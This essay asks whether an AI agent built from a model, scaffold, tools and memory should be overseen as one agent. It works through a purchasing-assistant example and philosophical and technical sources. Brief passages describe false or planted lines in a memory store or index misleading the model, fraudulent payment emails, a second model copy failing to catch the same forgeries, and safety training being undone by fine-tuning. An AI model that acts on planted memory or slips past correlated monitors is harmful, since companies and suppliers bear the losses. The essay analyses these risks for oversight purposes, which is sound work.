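# Whether an AI model with tools, memory and retrieval should be overseen as one agent

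## What the system is made of, and what "a single agent" can mean

An AI agent, as software companies now use the phrase, is a system in which a language model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The model itself is a program that takes in text and produces text, using a large set of numbers, called weights, that training fixes before anyone uses the model. A model alone cannot look up a current price or send an email, so developers connect it to tools (programs it can call by writing a request), a memory store (files or a database that keep text from one session to the next) and a retrieval system, which picks passages from a store and puts them in front of the model. The software that connects these parts is the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness.

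Developers, corporate customers, outside testers and regulators all have to oversee systems like this, but they disagree about what they are overseeing. Some treat the whole assembly as one agent. Others assess only the model and regard the rest as equipment. Engineers with a security background often prefer to treat the system as separate parts, each with its own controls. A more recent proposal draws the boundary around whatever processes share stable goals, which may include more or less than the product a customer buys. Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether test results for a bare model still hold once it has tools and memory, and whether a memory store can give a system goals that its model did not have.

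### One order, step by step

An imaginary assistant buys office supplies for a company of two hundred people. It has a search function for the company's supplier contracts, a notes file, an email account and a payment tool that charges a company card. One morning the office manager types that the second floor is out of printer paper and toner.

Before the model produces anything, the scaffold builds a prompt, and the manager's sentence is a small part of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt begins with standing instructions and tool definitions, followed by a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then any instructions the customer has saved, then a description of the local machine. The user's request comes last. For the purchasing assistant, the equivalent would be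 a page of buying rules, a $500 limit on payments without approval, the format for each tool request, and finally the line about toner. All of this has to fit in the context window, the text the model can read when it produces its next output.

The model's output is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's page for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A request consists of a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The developer's program reads the request, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the output contains no request, or until the process stops for another reason, such as a length limit or a refusal.

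The toner order might take six calls:

1. The model requests the notes file. The scaffold returns its contents, which include a line that toner from supplier A leaked in March and another that twelve chairs are on order.
2. The model requests a contract search for paper and toner from supplier B. The retrieval system finds three passages with prices, and the scaffold puts them in the context window.
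3. The model requests a payment of $312. The scaffold compares the sum with the limit, runs the payment and returns a confirmation number.
4. The model requests an email to the supplier with the delivery address, and the scaffold sends it.
5. The model requests a new line in the notes file: paper and toner ordered, expected Thursday. The scaffold writes it.
6. The model produces a short message to the manager, with no tool request in it, and the loop ends.

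The model may look at the notes early because it has been instructed to. When a developer turns on the file store in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Anthropic's servers add text to the prompt instructing the model to view its memory directory before anything else and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the cycle as a set of update rules. At step *t* the system takes an observation $o_t$ from the environment and retrieves relevant memory $m_t$. The model, written $\pi_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, then proposes an action on the basis of those two:

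$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

Validators check the proposal, the system executes the validated action, and the environment and memory update to their states at *t* + 1. The check matters because some actions are harder to undo than others. A contract search only reads data, but Xu lists payments among the high-risk, irreversible operations, which should trigger further verification or human confirmation.

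Anthropic runs the loop for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the customer's program mostly receives the answer and a record of what ran. Anthropic has also trained its models on thousands of successful runs that use the exact request formats of certain common tools, including the memory directory, so part of the skill in using those tools is in the weights rather than the scaffolding.

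### What lasts from one call to the next

The model keeps nothing from any of the six calls. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the model as a function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, which takes a prompt *p* to an answer *a* and retains nothing afterwards. The model can mention Thursday's delivery in the sixth call only because the scaffold has sent it the earlier text again.

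Engineers call this statelessness. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer by default sends the full conversation with every request, so the developer can include earlier messages in the model's name that the model never wrote. The purchasing company could insert a line in which the assistant promises a supplier early payment, and at the next call the model would receive that line in the same form as text it had produced.

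Some providers let developers avoid resending the whole conversation with each request, but this does not give the model a memory. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores the conversation on its servers, so the developer sends only the new messages. The record expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI has a comparable option, but according to Bolin, Codex does not use it, mainly to keep its requests stateless. Providers also store computation from earlier calls and reuse it to cut costs, but only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one, so the stored computation adds no information that the prompt lacks.

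When the conversation in a long job has nearly filled the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. One item is encrypted, and Bolin describes it as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of what came before. The customer cannot read this item, so a supervisor who kept a copy of every prompt still could not read everything in them.

So anything that lasts must be in the weights, a store, or the outside world. The weights stay the same unless the developer trains the model further. A store can be a notes file or the saved record of a conversation. In the outside world, the $312 has left the account and the email is in the supplier's inbox, whatever happens to the software. Xu's rules make a similar distinction, since they give a time index to the memory and the environment but not to $\theta$.

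Commercial products vary mainly in what they store and for whom. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry over between sessions: instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes. In the Claude chat application, paying users can search their old conversations by retrieval, and each search appears as a tool call.

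### Three changes to the assistant

The parts of the system that persist are stored separately, so someone can change one without changing the others. Three such changes to the purchasing assistant show most of what people disagree about.

In the first case, the company replaces the model and keeps the notes. This is easy because the notes file belongs to the customer, and a scaffold such as Codex can send its requests to any service that follows the same interface. The new model reads the notes about the leaking toner and the chairs and continues the work, though it may act a little differently. Perhaps the old model avoided supplier A for everything, while the new one avoids it only for toner. Replacing the model can also change the scaffold's instructions. Codex, for example, has instructions written for particular models, and these change with the model.

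Now suppose an administrator wipes the notes but leaves the weights, the tools and the card unchanged. If the manager asks for chairs the next day, the assistant may well buy twelve more, because its prompt contains no record of the first twelve. The first order still stands, and the supplier will invoice for it.

The last change gives two different models one notes file. One model buys paper and toner, the other buys furniture, and each has its own scaffold. Under Anthropic's design, the developer chooses the storage behind the memory directory, and a later conversation continues from the same memory if the developer's program serves the same store. A developer can therefore give two applications the same store. Shared stores already exist in a milder form. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that in a product now in public beta, memory belongs to a channel and not to a person,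 and the whole workspace shares what comes from its public channels. In the purchasing case, if the furniture model mistakenly writes that supplier B has closed, the other model will find that line among its own notes. Unless someone has labelled the entries, it can't tell which model wrote each one.

### Model, harness, environment, user

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of work up to the end of August 2026, offer a compact notation for all this. For any reported result, they argue, the relevant unit is

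$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

| Letter | What it covers | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| *M*, model | The language model | The trained weights |
| *H*, harness | Prompts, context building, memory, tool formats, planners, checks, retries, identity and credentials, user controls | The buying rules, the notes file, the $500 check, the card details and the email login |
| *E*, environment | What the system can observe, which actions are open to it, how things change and with what consequences | The contract archive, the suppliers, the card network, the stock room |
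| *U*, delegating user | The person or institution that sets the objective and grants the authority | The company, through its office manager |

A tool belongs in two rows, since the format of a payment request is part of *H* and the bank that moves the money is part of *E*. Zhu and Cai keep affected people out of the last row, *U*, because someone can bear the consequences of a system without having delegated anything to it. Supplier B, dropped over a false note, would be such a party, and Zhu and Cai argue that people in its position need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. A clerk who approves payments above $500 is not part of *U* either, because she acts on the company's behalf.

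Zhu and Cai use "configured system" for everything the four letters stand for. The term is more useful if it covers only *M* and *H*, meaning a particular model with its particular scaffold, tools, memory store and permissions. This narrower sense leaves out the world the system acts on and the company it acts for.

The first two changes are easy to write in this notation. Replacing the model turns (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*) into (*M*′, *H*, *E*, *U*), if we ignore the model-specific instructions. Wiping the notes turns *H* into an *H*′ with an empty file. With shared notes there are two systems, (*M*₁, *H*₁, *E*, *U*) and (*M*₂, *H*₂, *E*, *U*), and one file that belongs to both *H*₁ and *H*₂. The notation fits this case less well, because the file is memory for the model that buys toner but also part of the outside world, where another system keeps changing it.

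Perhaps no notation could avoid this. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as state that developers have moved out of the model, and treats the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance. It takes that idea from the philosophers' extended mind argument, on which a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, but does not adopt the argument's stronger conclusions about what exists. Other authors draw the line where it suits their purpose. Van Duijn and colleagues treat an agentic language model as the model plus the harness. Xu gives memory, tools and validators a letter each and includes the environment, but has no letter for the user. An overseer can use such a list of parts to identify what to inspect, but not to determine how many agents the system contains.

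### Four senses of "a single agent"

Answering that question requires specifying what "a single agent" means. The phrase can mean at least four things, and the purchasing assistant can be a single agent in some of these senses but not in others.

A single agent may mean a single bearer of capabilities, the thing that can do the task. Neither the model nor the card can buy toner at the contract price alone, so the bearer of that capability is the configured system. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear once it has a harness. Other abilities belong to the model itself. It needs no tools to write a courteous complaint in French, and if the company replaced the model, its assistant might no longer do this well. The bearer is harder to identify when a scaffold calls the same model twice, once to draft an answer and once to criticise the draft, which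 engineers call "self-reflection". Van Duijn and colleagues remark that it is debatable whether the model or the harness is doing the reflecting.

"A single agent" may also mean a single bearer of goals, something that steers towards one coherent set of ends and finds another route when the first is blocked. The purchasing assistant's goals could come from several places. Its prompt contains an instruction to keep the stock room full at the lowest contract price, training may have left the model with tendencies of its own, and the notes might come to include a line about cutting spending by a tenth before December. These could all amount to one goal, or they could conflict. Suppose the scaffold starts a subagent (a further model call or loop that does part of the task) and instructs it to close a deal with a supplier by five o'clock, while the main loop is still working to get the price down.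 The company has bought one product, but it contains two conflicting aims. A system can also be capable without having goals. Zhu and Cai give the example of a robot controller that moves competently without maintaining any long-term objective.

Persistence is a separate matter again. To ask whether Monday's assistant is the one that ordered the chairs on Friday is to ask what has to stay the same. It can hardly be the instance, meaning one running copy of the model. Since every request carries its whole history, the provider is free to send the six calls of the toner order to six different copies, and nobody at the company would notice. A better candidate is the thread, a series of calls tied together by a shared conversation or memory record. But the record is itself a mixture. Zhu and Cai warn that conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record, a learned skill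 and durable authority are not interchangeable. In the purchasing case these would be the current exchange with the manager, the note about leaking toner, the open chair order, a saved routine for comparing quotes, and the standing permission to use the card. Wiping the notes destroys some of these and leaves the permission in force. So one observer, who goes by the weights, will count the wiped assistant as the same agent and the assistant with the new model as a different one, and another, who goes by the notes, will count them the other way round. (Some critics doubt that anything here persists in the way an agent should.)

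Finally, "a single agent" can mean a single thing to which people attribute actions. Someone who sees a payment on a card statement and asks what made it can trace it to a credential. Credentials are stored in the harness, so the statement looks the same after the system's model is changed or its memory is wiped. Attribution in this sense depends on records and how people read them. Legal responsibility for the payment is a separate matter and will fall on a person or a company.

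The shared notes file shows how far the four can diverge. If both models use the same card and mailbox, Supplier B sees one buyer in its email. A tester who wants to know whether the assistant can spot a forged invoice has to test both models, since one may catch what the other misses. The notes form one continuous history, though two models wrote it and neither could have written all of it. The models might have one set of goals if both follow the same buying rules, or two if training has left them with different habits for cases the rules do not cover. Someone would have to watch what both models do in those cases to find out.

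## The case for treating the whole system as one agent

Suppose the purchasing assistant stops ordering from supplier B because of a false line in its notes. An inspector who looked at the model and the notes separately would find a working model and a sentence about a supplier. People who want to oversee the whole system as one agent are thinking of cases like this, where the model and the things around it produce an action together. Their arguments draw on a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, a proof about the resources needed to look things up, and an essay about the misuse of language models.

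### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory works normally, hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same was true of Otto before he opened the notebook.

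They then add Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. He walks to 51st Street. Nothing inside the two men's heads accounts for the difference, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that part of what each man believes is in his notebook. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Information counts as a belief because of the part it plays in guiding thought and action, and it can play that part from outside the skin.
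2. The entries in Otto's notebook guide him as Inga's memories guide her.
3. The entries are therefore among Otto's beliefs, and Otto, considered as an agent, is his body and his notebook together.

If two copies of the purchasing assistant have the same weights, tools and instructions, but only one copy's notes file includes the line about supplier B having closed, the copies will probably buy from different suppliers.

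Clark and Chalmers do not think every notebook qualifies, and they list four features that make Otto's case convincing. The table applies these features to the assistant's notes file and to a web search that a developer might add.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Notes file | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes, if the scaffold instructs the model to read the file first, as Anthropic's memory tool does | Usually no, since the model searches only on some tasks |
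| The information is directly available, without difficulty | Yes for a short file; retrieval from a long one can miss a line | Partly, since results come quickly but change from day to day |
| He automatically endorses what he finds | Often, though nothing forces the model to follow a note | It should not, because anyone can publish a web page |
| He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | At most loosely, and only for lines the model wrote | No |

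Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their criteria for being part of a person's mind, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. A language model with a search tool comes close to fitting this description. It relies on search for anything recent and is good at searching, so whether the tool meets the criteria depends mostly on how much the model trusts the results, which the developer can influence.

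The more readily a model accepts what its store contains, the better the store qualifies as part of the agent, but the easier it is for an attacker to plant a false line there. Only the requirement that the agent has endorsed the information in the past would exclude the planted line. Clark and Chalmers call that requirement arguable, because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but give no definite answer.

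Clark and Chalmers also discuss an objection that resembles the view of the model as the agent and everything else as equipment. It holds that a mind is the portable core that a person can bring to any task, and that a calculator or a notebook is an extra. They have some sympathy with this objection, and they accept that the brain is a proper object of study in its own right. But they think the real requirement is reliability, and an outside resource can be as reliable as memory. In the purchasing assistant, it isn't obvious which part is the core, because the company could replace the model in an afternoon and keep years of notes.

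### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

The best-known objection comes from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), which jokingly asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers, on Clark's behalf, that it was coupled to the mathematician. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to conclude that a notebook is part of a thinker because the two interact closely. The nerves that lead to a muscle also interact closely with it, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa add that if reliable access and trust were enough, a rock that someone always carried and trusted could become part of that person's memory.

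They think the nature of the process inside the notebook or the rock should decide the matter, and judging that requires a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process thinking. They admit that psychology has no well-established account. They propose that thinking involves representations whose content does not come from convention. A white flag means surrender because people have agreed that it does, and the ink marks in Otto's notebook get their meaning in the same way. A thought about a tree is about the tree without anyone's agreement.

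Every line in the purchasing assistant's notes also has derived content, since it means what it does because of how people use English. But this doesn't clearly support the view that the model alone is the agent, because it is disputed whether anything inside a language model has non-derived content. If nothing does, the model fails the requirement too, and there is no mind for the notes file to extend.

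Several philosophers have replied to the pencil example. Clark (2006) argues that a part of a thinking system need not think by itself, just as a single brain region would do little thinking outside the brain. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both the charge of fallacy and the demand for a mark of the cognitive. Zed Adams (a different Adams) and Chauncey Maher give a more qualified reply in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but think it remains unclear when thinking spreads across a closely connected system. Their condition is that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it represents. One possible test in the purchasing assistant is what happens after a delivery from supplier B contradicts the note that B has closed. The loop comes closer to meeting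 the condition if it detects the conflict and corrects the file than if the false line stays there for months.

An overseer can ignore much of this dispute. Adams and Aizawa do not deny that Otto's notebook causally affects where he walks, so both sides can agree that nobody can predict the assistant's purchases without reading its notes. They disagree about whether the notes are part of the agent or something it reads, but an auditor could inspect the file just as carefully either way. The answer does affect what counts as a change to the agent. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. By analogy, someone who edits the notes file alters the agent, and an overseer who accepts this would have reason to review edits to memory as well as new versions of the model.

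### The Library Theorem

Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, tries to quantify how much a store adds, which Otto's story doesn't do. He begins with a simplified picture of the whole system. The context window holds at most a fixed amount of text, which he calls a page, and a store outside it holds *N* pages. At each step the AI model reads one page and writes one, and it can't use anything on the other pages until it reads them.

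Mainen compares two kinds of store. In the sequential kind, the model can fetch any page by number but has no information about its contents before reading it. The indexed kind has a B-tree, a structure databases have used since the 1970s. The top page of the index divides the entries into *b* ranges and points to a page for each. That page divides its range again, and so on down to the page with the data. He assumes the entries have an order, as names and part numbers do, and that the index already exists and stays up to date.

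The number of pages the model must read to find one item is then

$$R_{\text{seq}} = \frac{N+1}{2} \text{ on average, and } N \text{ at worst}$$

$$R_{\text{idx}} \le \lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$$

Without an index, the model may have to read every page in the store to find an item, and if the item's location is random, it reads about half of them on average. An index lets the model cut the remaining possibilities by a factor of *b* with each page it reads.

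Suppose the purchasing assistant has 1,000 pages of order history, and each index page has room for ten pointers. Without the index, finding one old order takes about 500 reads on average. With it, the model reads three index pages and then the right page of orders, four reads in all. The difference grows when the assistant adds to the store as it works. Suppose a job starts with an empty store and has 100 steps, each of which adds a page and looks up one item. Without an index, the worst case is 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 reads. With one, it is at most 300. Over *T* steps, the total grows roughly as $T^2$ without an index and as $T \log_b T$ with one, where $b$ is the number of pointers per index page.

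As an argument for the whole system, this becomes:

1. A model can use only the text in front of it.
2. In a long job with a large store, what it can do within a given budget therefore depends on how cheaply it can reach the right page.
3. An index reduces that cost from something proportional to *N* to something proportional to log *N*, without any change to the weights.
4. The ability to do such jobs within the budget therefore belongs to the model together with its store.

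Mainen's proof supports the claim that the capability is a property of the model and its indexed file system together. Citing Clark and Chalmers, he also describes the combination as a different cognitive system from the model alone, but the proof does not establish that. It would apply equally to a clerk with a card index, and Adams and Aizawa could accept all of it and still call the card index a tool.

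He also ran experiments. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, had to find the value attached to a random key, with ten entries on each page. In a store of 500 entries it read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page when it could first look at a table of contents. Then Mainen shuffled the table of contents so that its entries pointed to the wrong pages. Accuracy fell to 58%, compared with 94% when there was no index at all. For oversight this is probably his most useful result. The model followed the bad index and did worse than it would have done with none, and a test without the index would have given no warning. (How much scaffolds change test results in general is a wider empirical question.)

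An index helps a stronger model less, at least when the pages are in order. GPT-5.4 found entries in sorted pages by repeatedly halving the range left to search, and needed a median of five reads at 500 entries. An index has an exponential advantage over pages in no known order. Mainen describes the remaining gap between sorted pages and an index as exponential too, but this seems too strong on his own assumptions, because halving takes about $\log_2 N$ reads and a B-tree about $\log_b N$, which differ only by a constant factor.

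The theorem also concerns what a model and its store can do together, and a model may not use its store. Mainen replaced the random keys with encyclopedia facts about ordinary English words, and gave GPT-4o-mini a two-level index that listed sections and then the pages within each. Accuracy was 90% with 100 entries, 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. At 200 entries, 22 of the 30 runs used up their entire budget of text, and most runs never opened a page of data. Mainen's explanation is that the model had seen these subjects in training and kept generating plausible answers when it should have been reading. With a single table of contents, accuracy was still 100% at 200 entries. He reports the drop only for this small model, which is now old, so current models may not do the same.

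Still, the case shows that the argument depends on the model actually using its index. A model that ignores its index has only the abilities of a bare model, and Mainen himself calls it a closed system. Clark and Chalmers similarly require that Otto rarely act without consulting his notebook. A store could therefore be part of the working system for one question and not for the next. The purchasing assistant might look up the contract price of an obscure bracket, because training gave it no idea of the answer, but guess the price of a common toner cartridge. To fix this, Mainen proposes that the model build the index, which requires understanding the material, and that ordinary code do the lookups. More of the system's competence would then come from the scaffold.

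### Context that the model does not have

The practical argument does not depend on what a mind is. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email may tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask them to open a document, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page or document, which a criminal need not show to the model that writes the email. Because the model can't tell such an email from an honest one, it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

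Their other examples have the same structure. Most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask concerns general laboratory biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading stories did fifty times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy on social media. Set out in steps, the argument is:

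1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on facts about its use.
2. The model often lacks those facts, and a person with bad intentions can withhold them.
3. Most questions about safety therefore have no answer until someone specifies the setting in which the model will work.

The purchasing assistant could receive an email asking it to send supplier B's next payment to a new bank account. The email could read the same whether supplier B has changed banks or a fraudster has taken over its mailbox. No model could tell which had happened from the email alone, but a scaffold that compares the account number with a list the company has confirmed by telephone may be able to.

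Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks that plant instructions in a model's input. They also make exceptions for outputs that are objectionable however they are used, such as sexual images of children or memorised copyrighted text. They first included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the subject consented. They do not think testing or training the model is useless, and O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong at the model level.

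The essay predates most of the systems under debate. A model that can open the link, search earlier correspondence and check a list of suppliers has some of the context that was missing in 2024. It gets that context from its scaffold, which is a reason to assess the two together. A person with bad intentions can still divide a task so that no single system sees enough of it.

The argument points to a unit wider than the configured system. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which belong to the people who receive the emails. In Zhu and Cai's notation, the safety question involves the environment *E* and the user *U* as well as the model and harness. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a model that nobody can misuse with a computer that nobody can misuse, and the comparison works because a computer's safety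 depends on its setting too. So someone could accept all of their reasoning and assess the whole deployment without describing any of it as an agent.

### How a search tool could share a goal

Calling the whole system an "agent" adds a claim about goals, which creates a difficulty for the whole-system view. If a single agent is a set of parts with shared goals, the contract search, the notes file and the payment tool seem to be excluded, because they have no goals.

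Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether companies, courts and committees can be agents, suggests a way round this. They begin with a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. It counts as an agent because it has states that represent how things are and states that specify how they should be, and it can act to make things match what is specified. The robot is an agent even though its wheels have no goals. On this account, the parts of an agent share a goal when the whole has one and is organised so that they serve it. The contract search can give the purchasing assistant its information about prices, much as a camera gives the robot its information about the table.

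List and Pettit focus mostly on groups whose members have views of their own, and their reason for treating some of these groups as agents also applies to scaffolds with several subagents. For example, three subagents might assess a new supplier. Each considers whether the supplier is cheaper and whether it is reliable, and favours switching only if both are true.

| | Cheaper? | Reliable? | Switch? |
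|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent. To avoid this, the developer might have the scaffold take the majority view on price and on reliability, then derive the decision from those two. The assistant would then change supplier even though two of its three subagents opposed the change. An overseer who interviewed the subagents one at a time would predict the wrong decision. List and Pettit use cases with this structure to argue that a group's attitudes need not match its members', and that explaining what the group does can require treating it as an agent.

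However, they also require a group agent's views and aims to hold together reasonably well across different issues and over time, so one odd result is not enough. A scaffold that passes each question to a new set of subagents and keeps no record of earlier decisions may produce a series of verdicts that no single agent would hold. So how the system is organised matters more than how many parts it has, and one needs some way to tell whether it has any aims.

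### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment for identifying agents, which it defines as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that exactly fits a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it is not an agent because it would not move if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, and ice sends it the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

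$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The figures reverse, and a mouse that is trying to get cheese will switch to the left.

Kenton and colleagues represent this as a causal graph in which every ordinary variable, such as the mouse's choice or its position, is paired with a variable for the rule behind it. If changing the rule for where the cheese goes changes the mouse's rule for choosing, the graph has an arrow from the first rule to the second. To separate aims from habits, they then check what happens when the choice is cut off from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same square whatever it does. If the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese, it should now stop adjusting its choices when the cheese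 moves.

For the purchasing assistant, the equivalent of moving the cheese might be a change in which supplier sells the better toner cartridges. Supplier A, whose cartridges leaked in March, fixes its seals, and supplier B's cartridges begin to leak.

The notes file does nothing on its own. It keeps the line about March until something rewrites it, so it fails the test in the same way as the rock.

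A model on its own has fixed weights, so the same prompt will produce the same range of outputs as before. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about software trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards its actions earn. They say the trained policy is in general not an agent, but the training process as a whole is, because it would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects. They also give the example of a thermostat, which does not adapt if the heater starts to cool the room. Its designers would have made it differently if heaters cooled rooms.

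Language models complicate this verdict. If a tester types that supplier B's toner now leaks, the model will very likely choose supplier A. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and natural language makes informing them easy. Strictly speaking, though, the tester has changed only the prompt, not the model's rule for turning prompts into outputs. If the graph were redrawn so that the prompt formed part of the rule, the model would pass, but only in combination with the prompt and only if someone supplied the news.

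When the office manager complains about a leak, the model writes a line in the notes. At the next order, it reads the line and buys from supplier A. The system has changed its buying rule because the effects of buying have changed, so the running loop passes the main part of the test. This fits the definition in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, in which agents use feedback from the world to adapt how they act. The loop passes only if the news reaches it. If complaints about toner go to a help desk whose messages the assistant cannot read, it will keep buying from supplier B indefinitely.

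The check on habits is harder to pass. Suppose the assistant learns that a central warehouse now replaces every toner order with the same brand, whichever supplier the assistant chooses. If it aims to keep the printers clean, it should stop taking into account which supplier's cartridges leak, but if it merely obeys a line saying "avoid supplier B", it will go on avoiding that supplier. Nobody can tell which of these the assistant is doing from how its components are connected, but a company could run the trial in a test account.

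The loop passes, but it may still be more than one agent. Kenton and colleagues group decisions together when they serve the same objective, so a subagent that aims to close a deal by five o'clock and a main loop that aims for the lowest price would count as two. The number of agents also depends on how detailed the graph is. They analyse a common design in reinforcement learning in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, acts on those predictions. These are two agents with different objectives in a detailed graph, but one agent in a coarser graph.

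This example may be the best technical reason for assessing a system as a whole. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system was not trying to influence the world or its reward, since the critic's objective is to predict accurately. Kenton and colleagues regard that conclusion as wrong. The coarse graph with one agent gives the right answer. The detailed graph is also accurate, but to use it the analyst would need a way to measure the two components' joint influence. An inspector could make the same mistake with an AI system in which one model call proposes purchases and another scores them.

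The method has weaknesses that matter for drawing boundaries. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something appears as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the analyst includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out in its appendix that the method finds an agent in the mouse example when the graph includes the partner variables and none when it leaves them out, though the two graphs describe essentially the same situation. The paper offers a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no answer. An overseer could use such a measure to ask how much more goal-directed the model becomes when it has its notes and tools.

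Grouping decisions by shared objectives can also merge agents that should stay separate. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot who both want the person's preferences satisfied, but only the person knows those preferences. Their method assigns all of the pair's decisions to one agent. They call this result incorrect and suggest that a later version might separate the two with a condition on what each decision-maker can recall. The same method could also merge the office manager and the purchasing assistant, who both want a full stock room.

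## The case for assessing the model itself

The purchasing assistant's notes, buying rules and card limit belong to one company. Its model probably serves many others. The same weights might schedule operations at a hospital and answer customers at a bank, inside scaffolds that have little in common. People who want to assess the model itself accept that a system's behaviour depends on its surroundings. They think the model should still come first, because a fault in the weights is present in every one of these products. The argument runs as follows:

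1. The scaffold mostly follows rules that a programmer wrote, and an inspector can read them. The $500 limit is a line of code.
2. The choice of the next action comes from the weights. Nobody can read those in the same way, so testers have to find out by experiment what the model will choose.
3. The same weights run in many products, so a dangerous skill or disposition in them travels to all of them.
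4. Testers who find a flaw in the weights have therefore found a problem that every product has to deal with, and a developer who removes it there removes it everywhere.

The first two steps are slightly oversimplified, since retrieval systems often contain a small trained model that ranks passages. But in the toner order, only the language model decided what to buy.

Suppose training has left that model inclined to pay any invoice marked "urgent". The company might notice and add a rule that sends urgent invoices to a clerk. That rule doesn't protect the hospital or the bank, which have to discover the problem themselves.

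Safety engineers call this pattern a common mode failure. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe it as systems failing in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. It can also defeat a safeguard inside one product. Suppose the company has a second copy of the model check each invoice, and each copy misses 5% of forgeries. If the misses were independent, a forgery would get past both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. If both copies miss the same forgeries, the probability stays at one in 20 and the second check adds nothing. McDermid and colleagues raise this concern about any plan to use one AI model to check another. Even two different models will probably share limitations if their developers trained them on the same data.

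Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can also run them without the filters and limits that surrounded them before. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, Oxford and elsewhere, addresses this problem. Existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to undo it. The researchers instead filtered text on dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) out of the training data, and report that this makes a safeguard harder to remove. A companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, adds that refusal training and input filters could plausibly work only where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. A developer that publishes weights cannot know what scaffolds people will put around them, so it can assess only the weights in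 advance.

### Which measures belong in the weights

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that safety is not a model property, because models lack the context to tell good uses from bad. O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 that he agrees with several of their points but rejects the general rule. He thinks safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong in the system or in the setting where people use it. He argues that finding the best place to intervene takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding either level don't help.

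This modest claim is about where to put a safeguard, not where harm comes from. Someone could accept the phishing example and still want the model to refuse some other requests. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want this in a few cases. They and O'Keefe disagree mainly about how often the model is the right place for a safeguard.

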